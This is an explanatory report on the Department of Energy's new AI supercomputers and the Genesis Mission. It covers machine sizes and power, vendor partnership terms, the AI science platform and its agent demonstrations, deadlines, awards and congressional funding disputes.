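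The switch to Vera Rubin could increase Solstice's power use considerably. Nvidia estimated that the first nine buildings at Portsmouth would hold 1.5 million chips in 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity, or about 2.8 kilowatts per chip. If Solstice's new chips need the same, 100,000 of them would use about 280 megawatts. DOE would then have to find more power or accept fewer chips. Solstice would still use less power than one building at Portsmouth, where SB Energy plans an average of 472 megawatts of computing capacity per building.

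The upgraded computing center at Los Alamos can use about 70 megawatts. At the same 2.8 kilowatts per chip, Mission and Vision could have roughly 25,000 chips between them at most, and fewer if the laboratory's other machines need some of that power.

### Which machine suits which work

Solstice is the only one of the six that is clearly large enough to train a large general-purpose model. Nvidia wants researchers to use both Argonne machines to train "frontier models" for open science, according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*. The researchers would use Nvidia's software to split the training across many chips and to run the finished models, which would power AI agents that help with research.

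Equinox and Lux are better suited to smaller jobs, such as training a model for one scientific field, adapting an existing model or running models for many researchers. A team could train a fairly large language model on Lux if it had the whole machine for a few months, but Oak Ridge has already divided its time among many users.

Lux can also run simulations, because AMD kept substantial double-precision ability in its chips. Equinox's suitability for simulations is harder to judge, because some versions of Nvidia's Blackwell chip are much weaker in double precision than others, and HotHardware noted that Nvidia had not specified the version.

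Discovery, Mission and Vision are for both simulation and AI. Discovery will take over much of Frontier's role in open science. In October 2025, Nvidia described Mission as the machine for NNSA's classified applications and Vision as the one for unclassified research. Lux also cannot do classified work. Its security level is the same as Frontier's, which allows export-controlled data. Oak Ridge plans to add protections for health records and for technical weapons data covered by arms-export rules.

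### How a laboratory normally buys a supercomputer

In an ordinary purchase, a laboratory decides what it needs several years ahead, often before the chips exist. It publishes its requirements, vendors compete, and the winner develops and installs the machine, which the laboratory tests before accepting. The government pays, and DOE decides how to divide the computing time. Summit cost $200 million and took four years to build, according to Oak Ridge Today (2018).

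DOE still makes ordinary purchases. The DOE Office of Science's March 2026 schedule lists Lux, Equinox and Solstice as partnerships, but it gives project numbers to Discovery and to Doudna, a forthcoming machine at Berkeley, which suggests that both are ordinary purchases. The Los Alamos machines also look closer to ordinary purchases, although the laboratory had an unusually large part in their design. NNSA has not announced a vendor's share of the computing time for either one, and such a share would be hard to arrange on a classified machine.

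### How the Lux partnership works

Lux is the only partnership machine whose terms are reasonably clear. The arrangement has five main steps:

1. AMD invests in the machine alongside DOE. The two Oak Ridge machines cost more than $1 billion together, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*, but neither AMD's share nor the cost of Lux alone is public.
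2. DOE provides space in its Oak Ridge computing center, along with the storage system and the experienced staff already there.
3. The laboratory operates Lux on DOE's behalf, as it does Frontier.
4. Half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission, and researchers are to reach it through the mission's shared platform.
5. The other half goes to paying users. AMD uses some of it to develop and test its products, and offers some to other companies and public bodies.

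Lockwood understands that AMD will buy its time from Oak Ridge on a cost-recovery basis, paying what the time costs the laboratory to provide. If so, AMD contributes toward the machine and also pays to use it. In return, it gets a large test system run by people who have operated its chips on Frontier for years.

The laboratory operates Lux for DOE, so the department evidently controls it from day to day, but it is less clear who owns the hardware. The government could own all or part of it, or lease it from AMD. Ownership will matter when the chips become outdated and someone has to decide whether to sell, replace or keep them.

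### Who gets time on Lux

Oak Ridge expects to provide 3.5 million node-hours a year on Lux, equivalent to running 400 of the machine's slightly more than 500 servers all year. The remaining capacity presumably allows for maintenance and permanent services. The Genesis Mission's half is equivalent to about 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, running continuously.

On Frontier, by contrast, most of the time goes to the winners of INCITE and similar competitions, who do not pay for it.

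Paying customers on Lux must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period. That is enough to run 40 servers for the full six months, or 400 servers for 18 days. Projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years, which is more flexible than an annual competition.

The minimum still excludes most small users. With eight chips in each server, it is 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour. The paid half has 875,000 node-hours in each six-month period, enough for five customers buying the minimum, but AMD's own use also comes out of that total.

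### Is the partnership model better?

DOE's main argument is speed. In the Argonne National Laboratory announcement, it said that the United States needs new kinds of partnership to win the AI race, and it promised that Lux would be built at "record speeds". Lux entered the TOP500 list less than 13 months after its announcement. Discovery, which DOE announced on the same day, will not arrive until 2028.

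Much of the difference in delivery time between Lux and Discovery comes from the choice of hardware. Lux uses chips and servers that AMD and HPE were already selling, whereas Discovery depends on a new generation of both. DOE could also have bought existing hardware quickly through an ordinary contract. Equinox uses the partnership model and a chip already on the market, but it missed its delivery date.

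Private capital is a better argument for sharing a machine with its vendor. Lockwood points out that the Genesis Mission began without additional funding, so DOE could not just order a machine with 100,000 chips. Researchers gain more from half of a machine that a vendor helps pay for than from a whole one that Congress never funds. Whether DOE got a good price is harder to judge, because that depends on how much AMD invested in return for its access.

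The model may limit competition. In an ordinary purchase, rival vendors can offer a better machine or a lower price, but it is not clear that they had that chance with Lux, Equinox or Solstice. Oak Ridge says it chose partners with a proven record, including their work on Frontier, according to OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). That record is a good reason to expect AMD and HPE to deliver a working machine, but a weaker reason to skip bids, since the companies that won the last contract would always have the best record.

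Dependence on vendors is another concern, because researchers who adapt their software to one company's chips may need months to move it to another's. DOE has reduced this risk somewhat by using AMD chips at Oak Ridge and Nvidia chips elsewhere, but Nvidia supplies four of the six machines and is the only chip supplier for OpenAI's Portsmouth campus.

A partner can also leave. OLCF's 2025 announcement described Lux as using Oracle's cloud infrastructure, but Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. Oak Ridge finished the machine anyway, so Oracle was evidently not essential there. Oracle may be harder to replace at Argonne, where Lockwood thinks Equinox will be a section of Oracle's cloud installed in the laboratory's building. If so, Oracle might run much of the system, and Argonne's staff would have less control over it than Oak Ridge's staff have over Lux.

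The most important missing detail about Solstice is who can use it and on what terms. DBTA reports that the partnership will include "industry investments and use cases", which implies that companies will get some of the computing time. In August 2026, Lockwood still found it unclear who was paying for Solstice or exactly what research it was for. Argonne says both machines will serve scientific research for the Genesis Mission, and NVIDIA (2025) described Solstice as a machine for public researchers. Neither Argonne nor NVIDIA commits to giving these researchers a specific share of the computing time.

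Half of Solstice would give public researchers the equivalent of 50,000 chips, about 30 times what the Genesis Mission gets on Lux, while a tenth would give them 10,000, no more than is planned for Equinox alone. Oak Ridge has published how time on Lux is divided, and Argonne could do the same for Solstice before construction starts.

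## The Genesis Mission: what the order requires and how the platform works

Half of the computing time on Lux goes to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created with Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order requires DOE to connect the laboratories' computers, data and instruments in a single system for AI-assisted research, called the American Science and Security Platform. DOE operates the platform, though companies supply some of its computers and AI models. By late 2026, parts of the platform were working, and at least one team had used them in a real experiment.

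### What the order asks for

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order published in full in the Federal Register, compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The plan is to train AI models for particular sciences on the government's scientific datasets and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order sets no numerical target. The goal of doubling research productivity appears instead on the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website.

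The energy secretary is responsible for the mission within DOE and may hand its daily operations to a senior political appointee. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, leads the mission there and calls the vision an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The president's science adviser leads the mission across the government. DOE therefore controls the platform, but other agencies control their own data and contribute only as far as the law and their budgets allow. More than 15 agencies had joined by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). They include NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, as GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports.

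As far as is practicable, the platform must provide:

- computing power for simulation and for training and running AI models
- AI agents and other software that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate work
- computational tools, such as predictive models and design optimizers
- foundation models for particular scientific fields
- secure access to datasets
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct

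The order does not ask for a general-purpose frontier model.

### Rules on data, security and ownership

The platform may include open, government and proprietary datasets, along with synthetic data that DOE generates on its own computers. It must meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and supply chains. Outside users must follow the same rules, including those on export-controlled data. US law restricts sharing this technical information with foreigners even when it is not classified.

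The order requires "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users but does not define them. In March 2026, according to the DOE Office of Science, a group of experts from across DOE was still working out a plan for vetting and cybersecurity. The group's decisions could matter a lot to foreign scientists, who can compete for time on Frontier and Aurora through INCITE.

The rules on intellectual property are also unfinished. The order instructs DOE to write clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialization, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments, but it gives no deadline. It does not settle, for example, who owns a new alloy if a company's model proposes it, a university team improves it, and a robot at a national laboratory makes the first sample.

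The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), a group of laboratory teams that Rick Stevens of Argonne directs, does part of this work. One team matches companies with laboratories and drafts standard agreements, according to ModCon's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026). Companies will probably want these terms in writing before they contribute their most valuable data.

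### The deadlines and what DOE delivered

The order's deadlines run from November 24, 2025. DOE did not have to publish everything it produced to meet them, so for several deadlines the table gives only the nearest public evidence.

| Requirement | Due | What DOE delivered or showed |
|---|---|---|
| List of at least 20 scientific challenges (60 days) | January 23, 2026 | DOE announced 26 on February 12 |
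| Available computing, storage and networks (90 days) | February 22, 2026 | In March, DOE presented 17 initial infrastructure partners |
| First data and models, and a plan for adding outside data (120 days) | March 24, 2026 | By May, ModCon had assembled descriptions of more than 350 models and agents |
| Review of robotic laboratories and production facilities (240 days) | July 22, 2026 | Unclear |
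| First working demonstration for at least one challenge (270 days) | August 21, 2026 | DOE showed a video of the platform on July 22; an Oak Ridge team had used parts of it in April and May |
| First annual report to the president (one year) | November 24, 2026 | DOE published a fact sheet that day; the status of the full report is unclear |

The February announcement was probably on schedule. DOE had 60 days to send its list to the science adviser, who then had 30 days to review and expand it, so the public list could have come as late as February 22.

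For the working demonstration, the order required DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, and only if it had the money. DOE has two candidates besides the Oak Ridge experiment. One is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that NNSA's laboratories designed with AI and made with 3D printing. NNSA called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform." The agency dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful tests in May, and reports that it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to produce than with traditional manufacturing (NNSA 2026). The project used El Capitan and Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. But NNSA did not name any shared Genesis service that the designers used, so Aires Tide is better evidence for AI-assisted design than for a working platform.

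The other candidate is the July video, which DOE played at a summit in Washington after several delays. Some in the audience were disappointed it was not live, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video showed researchers choosing an AI model, getting a digital key and starting work without waiting for a purchase. DOE also announced that 278 research teams would get access, which suggests that most of them did not yet have it.

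The Oak Ridge experiment is the most convincing of the three. It used several of the platform's shared services to study living plants, more than three months before the deadline.

### The 26 challenges

DOE could produce its list quickly because it had started before the Genesis Mission existed. In late 2024, DOE offices collected 134 proposals for large AI projects, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). A first review cut them to 33 topics, and merging the overlapping ones left 26.

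Some of the challenges have measurable goals. DOE wants AI to make decisions about the electric grid 20 to 100 times faster and to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10 percent. Another challenge is to digitize eight decades of nuclear research and make it searchable. Others, such as "unifying physics from quarks to the cosmos", are so open-ended that it would be hard to say when DOE had met them.

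DOE's first call for outside research teams covered 17 scientific topics and four platform needs, such as translating old simulation software and protecting AI research from hackers. NNSA is handling the security challenges separately. By November 2026, the list had grown to 33 challenges and the mission had grown to 20 agencies, according to DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

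### The parts of the platform

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Laboratory supercomputers and commercial cloud servers | Frontier and Lux at Oak Ridge |
| American Science Cloud | Shared services through which researchers reach data, models and computers | A gateway to many language models |
| Curated data | Datasets in a usable format, with a description of what they contain | Searchable tables of critical-minerals data |
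| Scientific foundation models | Models that learn from broad data in one field and then adapt to several tasks | Fusion-FM, for magnetic fusion |
| AI agents | Programs in which a language model plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out | An agent that runs supercomputer jobs |
| Links to instruments | Connections that carry data and instructions between computers and laboratory equipment | A robotic greenhouse at Oak Ridge |

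Idaho National Laboratory says DOE's supercomputers have a combined computing power of more than 4 zettaflops in low precision while drawing only about 230 megawatts. Lux and DOE's three largest older machines together draw about 100 megawatts, so the lab's totals probably include Solstice, which Argonne has not built yet.

The American Science Cloud is mainly software that connects users to computers and data at many sites, and some of it runs on Amazon's commercial cloud. ModCon describes it as "not centralized servers". Congress funded it, according to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026). The American Science and Security Platform is broader and also includes the models that ModCon develops and the work of teams that NNSA funds.

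The cloud's Model Access Gateway gives researchers a single connection to many language models. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) describes plans for the cloud to host open models and to handle subscriptions to companies' models. A research team can then change models without signing a new contract or rewriting its software.

ModCon tested the agents at a workshop in April 2026. In one demonstration, a researcher asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to train a small model on Polaris, an older Argonne supercomputer. The agent wrote the program, logged in, moved the files, submitted the job and reported the result in under two minutes, according to Corley (2026), in *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections*. The model's task, recognizing handwritten digits, is a standard beginner's exercise, so the demonstration is evidence that an agent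 can operate a supercomputer but not that it can do research.

In a harder test, an agent moved an AI program called MATEY from Frontier, which has AMD chips, to Polaris, which has Nvidia chips. The agent fixed six errors and completed a training job in 55 minutes without human help. If agents can do this reliably for larger programs, DOE will have less reason to worry about depending on one chipmaker.

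### A plant experiment at Oak Ridge

The best-documented use of the platform is a 40-day study of how 360 pennycress plants respond to nickel in their soil. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. OPAL is a DOE project to build automated laboratories for biology.

1. A conveyor carries trays of plants past cameras day and night. The cameras record ordinary color images as well as infrared and fluorescence.
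2. Every hour, software prepares the new images and sends them to Frontier.
3. On Frontier, an image model marks which parts of each picture are plant. Other software then measures traits such as leaf area.
4. The measurements go into a shared data store on the platform.
5. A biologist types a question in ordinary English. An AI agent, using a language model through the Model Access Gateway, writes and runs a short program to find the answer. It returns the program along with the answer so that the biologist can inspect both.
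6. If the answer needs measurements that do not exist yet, the agent proposes a plan. It uses Frontier only after the biologist approves.

Most questions about existing data took three to ten seconds. New measurements on eight plants took about five minutes if Frontier had free processors, but up to two hours if the job had to wait in line. Rosendo and colleagues avoid most of this waiting by processing the images every hour, before anyone asks about them.

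On May 3, 2026, a biologist asked the agent to find plants whose leaf area had dropped by more than 30 percent that day. It found five and suggested that the watering system had failed. Technicians watered the plants, and by late the next morning four of the five had recovered. Under the old method, the results would have arrived only after the experiment ended.

The old method took about 12 hours of a scientist's time over the whole study. Rosendo and colleagues calculate that the new system cuts analysis time by a factor of roughly 600 and produces about 100 times as many measurements. Saving 12 hours in a 40-day experiment would not speed up science much. The bigger gain is that scientists can correct a problem while the plants are still alive. The biologists project that the system will at least double their productivity in studies where analysis is the main delay.

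The team still had to build a good deal itself, including the agents and the image model, and it relied on older tools outside the platform to move files and pass messages. The data store and the service that records each step were not yet fully part of the platform. The experiment tested the shared services fairly well, but it did not test whether they work across several laboratories, because the greenhouse and Frontier are both at Oak Ridge.

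### Incompatible data

For decades, laboratories have collected data in whatever format suited each instrument or project. Converting the files is often the easy part. At the April workshop, a team turned 95 files of critical-minerals data into 90 searchable tables in under two hours.

Ensuring that data from different places mean the same thing is harder. For instance, two laboratories may both have a column called "temperature", when one measured the sample and the other measured the surrounding air. A model trained on the combined table would learn something false, and no software error would reveal it. Even within the plant experiment, the team had to teach its agent that "greenness" referred to a particular ratio of color values.

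ModCon's answer is to attach several layers of description to each dataset. Basic metadata lets software find the data, and a "data card" explains the background and how the files fit together. The most important published datasets also get a longer datasheet on how scientists created the data and its limits. ModCon wants people to write these datasheets, because much of the relevant knowledge is known only to those who ran the experiment. AI can draft them, but they still require experts' time, which will probably limit how fast DOE can prepare its older data.

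### One login for 17 laboratories

Each laboratory has its own security rules and approval process. In May 2026, researchers still needed a separate account at each computing facility, and staff approved some data connections by hand. Corley wanted to fix both before October, since manual approval would not work for more than 100 teams.

The July demonstration included single sign-on, which lets a person use one login everywhere. The person's home institution confirms their identity, and the laboratories accept that confirmation instead of repeating the check. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, told FedScoop that this was an administrative problem as well as a technical one. Seventeen laboratories with different operators have to agree on whose checks they trust.

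A single login does not give everyone the same permissions. A researcher may be allowed to use an open dataset but not an export-controlled one, and still needs an allocation of computing time. AI agents complicate this, because an agent acting for a researcher should not have more access than the researcher does.

Agents at different sites also need a safe way to communicate. In the plant experiment, one agent ran in the cloud and another on Frontier, and they could not contact each other directly. Oak Ridge provided a message service that both could reach from inside their own networks, so neither system had to accept new incoming connections.

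### Data that must stay where it is

The order envisions training models on the government's data, but laboratories cannot simply copy classified, export-controlled or proprietary data into one place. Federated learning sends the model to the data instead. Each site trains its own copy of the model and sends back only the updated parameters. A central server combines these parameters and sends out the result for another round of training.

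In the basic version, the server takes a weighted average. If three laboratories have n₁, n₂ and n₃ training examples, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the parameters of their copies, the combined model is:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia tried federated learning on Meta's Llama 3 models. The laboratories continued training versions with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters on recent unclassified scientific papers. They later moved the system to classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models on proprietary data from all three sites.

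In a separate experiment, researchers linked Frontier, Aurora, Polaris and Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Berkeley, to adapt the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to chemistry. Each machine had data on different chemical tasks. After eight rounds, the combined model's test loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37. If the researchers measured loss in the usual way, the typical probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 25 percent to 69 percent. The combined model also did better than any model trained on one site's data alone.

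It is unclear whether either project is formally part of the Genesis Mission, but both address problems the platform has to solve. Memory was an early obstacle because one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which strained the shared servers the laboratories used to combine the copies. Scheduling is still difficult because every site has its own queue for computing time, and in the basic method the fastest site must wait for the slowest.

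Federated learning does not remove the security risk either, because a model can memorize some of its training data and an attacker may be able to recover that data from the parameters. The three weapons laboratories therefore review what they share. A model trained on classified data would presumably have to stay on classified machines, so the open part of the platform may benefit little from DOE's most distinctive data.

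### Checking what the models produce

The plant experiment includes a small example of why people still need to check the results. In a sample session that Rosendo and colleagues present as representative, the agent ranked the five plants with the largest leaves. A nickel-treated plant ranked first, at 110.23 square millimeters. The agent described this as "well above the control plants" and took it as a sign of strong tolerance. But two plants in the same ranking had received no nickel, and their leaves were less than 3 percent smaller.

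Automatic checks would probably miss this mistake, because the program could have run correctly and every number could be right even though the conclusion was too strong. The agent can compare its reports with a record of what the software did, but Rosendo and colleagues warn that a model has blind spots when it reviews its own output. The watering problem was easier to confirm because the technicians could water the plants and see what happened.

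Lawrence Livermore's presentation includes recommendations from a working meeting on Genesis agents. The riskier an agent's task, the less freedom it would have. For a literature search, logging the agent's actions and capping its spending might be enough. An agent that controls physical equipment would need a fixed procedure, the minimum necessary permissions, independent monitoring and a kill switch. Each serious run would leave a record of its inputs, model version, decisions, errors and any human corrections, so that someone else could repeat it.

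This is sensible advice, and the record-keeping seems to take little time. In the plant experiment, it added less than 1 percent to the running time. Expert review will take longer, because an agent can produce reports much faster than a scientist can read them carefully.

ModCon also has an evaluation team, which runs a public ranking of models on scientific tasks, and a safety team, which is building agents that look for weaknesses in a model and estimate how uncertain its answers are. Agents were still making basic mistakes at the April 2026 workshop, where some could not tell whether a supercomputer job was running or had stalled.

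### Which models the mission uses

DOE has not named a general-purpose frontier model that it is training for the Genesis Mission. The laboratories mostly use companies' general models, adapt open ones, and build smaller models for particular sciences. The table lists examples, including the Llama experiments, which may not formally be part of the mission.

| Model | Parameters | Use |
|---|---|---|
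| Claude, through Claude Code | Not published | Running supercomputer jobs in demonstrations |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | Generating text at large scale on Aurora |
| Llama 3 models | 1, 8 and 70 billion | Further training across three weapons laboratories |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | Adapting to chemistry across four supercomputers |
| OPAL image model | About 22 million in its standard form | Finding plants in images |

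The 70-billion-parameter Llama is about 3,000 times as large as the image model in the plant experiment, but the smaller model does a narrow job well and takes about ten seconds per image. Meta says Berkeley researchers are also using its image models Segment Anything and DINO in early Genesis projects.

Other specialized projects include Fusion-FM and GridFM 2.0, a Brookhaven-led effort to simulate up to a billion electric-grid scenarios in 24 hours. DOE's short descriptions of these projects do not give model sizes. Overall, companies supply the general models and DOE concentrates on its own scientific data, much as Lockwood recommended for FASST.

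DOE also writes about "self-improving" models. The software from ModCon's team for this work checks for signs that new experimental data no longer match what a model learned, then triggers more training. This is useful for an instrument whose behavior changes over time, but it is much closer to routine maintenance than to AI that designs more capable versions of itself.

The laboratories can already run a large model for many users. ModCon used 2,048 of Aurora's nodes, about a fifth of the machine, to process 1.4 billion tokens with Llama 3.3 in 35 minutes, or roughly 670,000 tokens per second. But Meta released that model in December 2024, and companies have since developed much stronger ones.

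ModCon's work on scientific reasoning models is the closest thing DOE has to a general model of its own. These models would take in several types of data and answer questions across fields. Solstice would be large enough to train a much more ambitious version, but DOE would first have to decide whether that is a better use of the machine than running companies' models for its researchers.

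## The Genesis Mission's money, partners and first-year results

Congress has not yet given the Genesis Mission the money it would need to train a large scientific model on Solstice. Scientific American noted that the program began without a defined budget, and DOE paid for its first year mostly with existing research funds. Officials have announced much larger sums, in the billions, but these are mainly other agencies' plans and companies' donated services.

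### What DOE has awarded

DOE announced the first awards, worth more than $320 million, in December 2025. ModCon, the group of laboratory teams that develops models, received $30 million, and the American Science Cloud received $40 million, according to AIP. The awards also funded robotics and automated laboratories.

In March 2026, DOE invited outside teams to apply for another $293 million. It received more than 5,000 proposals, which Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said was two and a half times as many as the department's next-largest call had drawn, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). On July 22, DOE selected 278 projects, or about one proposal in 18. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First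 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

One project, on using AI to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply, is to receive $60 million over three years. That is about a fifth of the funding for all 278 projects, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), implying a total of roughly $300 million. Gil put DOE's contribution at more than $250 million. By either figure, the other 277 projects would average less than $900,000 each, enough for a small team to test an idea.

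On October 8, DOE added 12 larger awards, which it calls Phase II, and six small ones. The 12 larger awards total $159 million, about $13 million each. In one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed simulation of its SPARC fusion device. In another, a team at the University of California San Diego will try to expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size to give AI models more to learn from. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects. The July and October selections add up to 296, so DOE presumably added one more in between.

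### How much of the money is new

The announcements overlap, and some describe money that nobody has yet provided, so adding them together would give a meaningless total.

| Announcement | Sum | Where the money comes from | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | More than $320 million | DOE's regular budget and the 2025 tax law | Awarded |
| Call for proposals, March 2026 | $293 million | Mostly DOE's regular budget | Available to applicants; overlaps with the selections below |
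| 278 selections, July 2026 | More than $250 million | DOE's budget | Selected for negotiation |
| 12 Phase II awards, October 2026 | $159 million | DOE's Office of Science | Awarded; may overlap with the July figure |
| Contributions from over 15 agencies, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Several agencies, including future budgets | No public split between new and existing money |
| Partnership with Japan, June 2026 | $1 billion | DOE and Japan | Agreement announced |
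| Industry commitments, November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Companies, much of it in services | Promised |

Congress provided some new money before the Genesis Mission existed. The July 2025 tax law included $150 million for civilian AI work at DOE and $115 million for NNSA, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Most of the rest came from DOE's annual appropriations or from funds laboratories set aside for exploratory research. Some of it went to projects the Office of Science was already supporting. Lockwood likewise understands that the $293 million was not new investment.

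If the July and October figures do not overlap, DOE announced at least $729 million of awards in the first year. The $265 million from the tax law could cover at most 36 percent of that, and probably covered less, because some of the NNSA share likely went to weapons work outside these awards.

An award also doesn't mean that DOE has spent the money. DOE stated in July that selection did not commit it to pay, and that it could cancel during negotiations. Even after both sides sign, a team draws the money gradually. Spending on the nuclear project would average $20 million a year.

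The 278 projects account for about 5 or 6 percent of the $5 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) mentions both figures in the same sentence, so a reader could easily take the full amount for the projects' budget. The White House described the agencies' contributions as a mix of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities.

The Defense Department supplies the largest publicly traceable share of the Genesis Mission's funding. In July it was "on track" to commit more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and more than $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, which Congress had not yet passed. NASA expected to contribute more than $100 million over several years.

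### What the president requested and what Congress has offered

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave DOE's Office of Science $8.25 billion, almost the same as the year before. That included $80 million more for the office's computing program. Congress set no separate budget for the new AI and quantum office that oversees Genesis.

For 2027, President Trump asked for $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office and a 13 percent cut to the Office of Science. The table compares the request with the House bill, using figures from the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

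| Program | 2026 budget ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Requested change | House bill ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | 1,116 | 1,104 | −1% | 1,180 |
| Materials, chemistry and X-ray sources | 2,528 | 2,146 | −15% | 2,780 |
| Biology and environment | 854 | 396 | −54% | 800 |
| Fusion | 806 | 755 | −6% | 800 |
| High-energy physics | 1,235 | 1,120 | −9% | 1,260 |
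| Nuclear physics | 866 | 791 | −9% | 870 |
| Whole Office of Science, including smaller programs | 8,250 | 7,139 | −13% | 8,525 |
| AI and quantum office | None | 1,200 | New | None |

The request would have protected computing and made the deepest cut in biology and environmental research. This is awkward for a mission with several biology challenges, because AI models of plant growth, for example, still require people to grow and measure plants.

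The $1.2 billion was for "seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge National Laboratories", according to the White House budget. Those seven match the two machines announced for Oak Ridge and the five for Argonne, including Solstice. So DOE apparently hoped for a lot of public money for machines it had presented as partnerships with private companies. If Congress does not provide the money, DOE will have to find it elsewhere, rely more on its partners or build less.

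Both chambers rejected the separate $1.2 billion budget, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The House still wants to increase the Office of Science's budget and told DOE to support Genesis from it. A Senate draft from November would let DOE spend up to about $467.8 million from three of its offices' budgets on Genesis-related work, which need not mean any extra money.

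The House and Senate have not agreed on a final bill. DOE is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Critics say DOE is diverting money from other science to pay for Genesis. They have fairly good evidence that existing research budgets fund much of it. IFP and Lockwood both trace most of the early awards to money DOE already had. DOE also called AI, and Genesis in particular, a "primary focus" of the Office of Science while requesting a $1.1 billion cut to the office in the same document.

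When DOE created the AI and quantum office in a November 2025 reorganization, scientists already feared that the Office of Science would shrink and become an "office of misfit research", the journalist Adrian Cho reported. One longtime observer told Cho, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

The sources disagree about where the proposed $1.2 billion for the AI office would come from. The House Science Committee says it would be reallocated from the Office of Science. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says it would come from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, which paid for many clean-energy projects. DOE is probably right about the legal source. For scientists, the effect would still have been much like a transfer, because the same budget would have cut $1.11 billion from the Office of Science, which funds their work, and given the AI office $1.2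 billion.

The House Appropriations Committee backed Genesis but directed DOE to keep Genesis spending consistent with the original purpose of the programs that pay for it, according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. The committee also wanted more detail on costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

Lawmakers had another reason to check DOE's accounts after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in June 2026 that DOE's reported 2025 budget did not fully match what Congress had appropriated. DOE had shifted money from wind and solar energy to water and geothermal energy, according to AIP. The finding does not concern Genesis and is not evidence that DOE broke the law to pay for the mission.

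In an interview that Zhang published on November 20, 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. Three days later, Wilkinson quoted him as saying that the mission is "limited by funding" and that DOE must make the case for additional investment. He also wants Congress to pass a law establishing Genesis permanently. Wanting new money does not rebut the reports, since a program that is short of funds has more reason to draw on other budgets.

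The disagreement is partly about what counts as diversion. The October awards include projects on particle physics, geothermal energy and enzymes, so those fields still benefit from the money. But researchers in those fields whose best ideas do not involve AI have less money to compete for. DOE could largely settle the dispute by publishing, for each program, the number and value of grants without an AI component that it made before and after Genesis began.

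### Agreements with companies

DOE announced agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its website had listed Amazon's cloud division, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI as collaborators at the mission's launch, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025).

OpenAI's agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records what both sides intend to do but normally does not oblige them to do it. Firm obligations come from later contracts for a particular purchase, research project or machine. The 24 agreements are therefore good evidence that companies want to take part, but not a reliable guide to what DOE will receive.

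The Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE launched in February 2026, is a more permanent arrangement. The research institute RTI International runs it for DOE. By July it included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, and DOE was opening it to universities. Gil said in November that about 70 organizations were taking part.

Members can contribute computing time, cloud credits, access to AI models, expertise or cash. In return, the consortium helps them find partners, respond to funding calls and arrange agreements through a single point of contact. Members also join working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). These groups may be worth more to a company than the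 events and introductions, because a data standard that suits its products could bring in customers for years.

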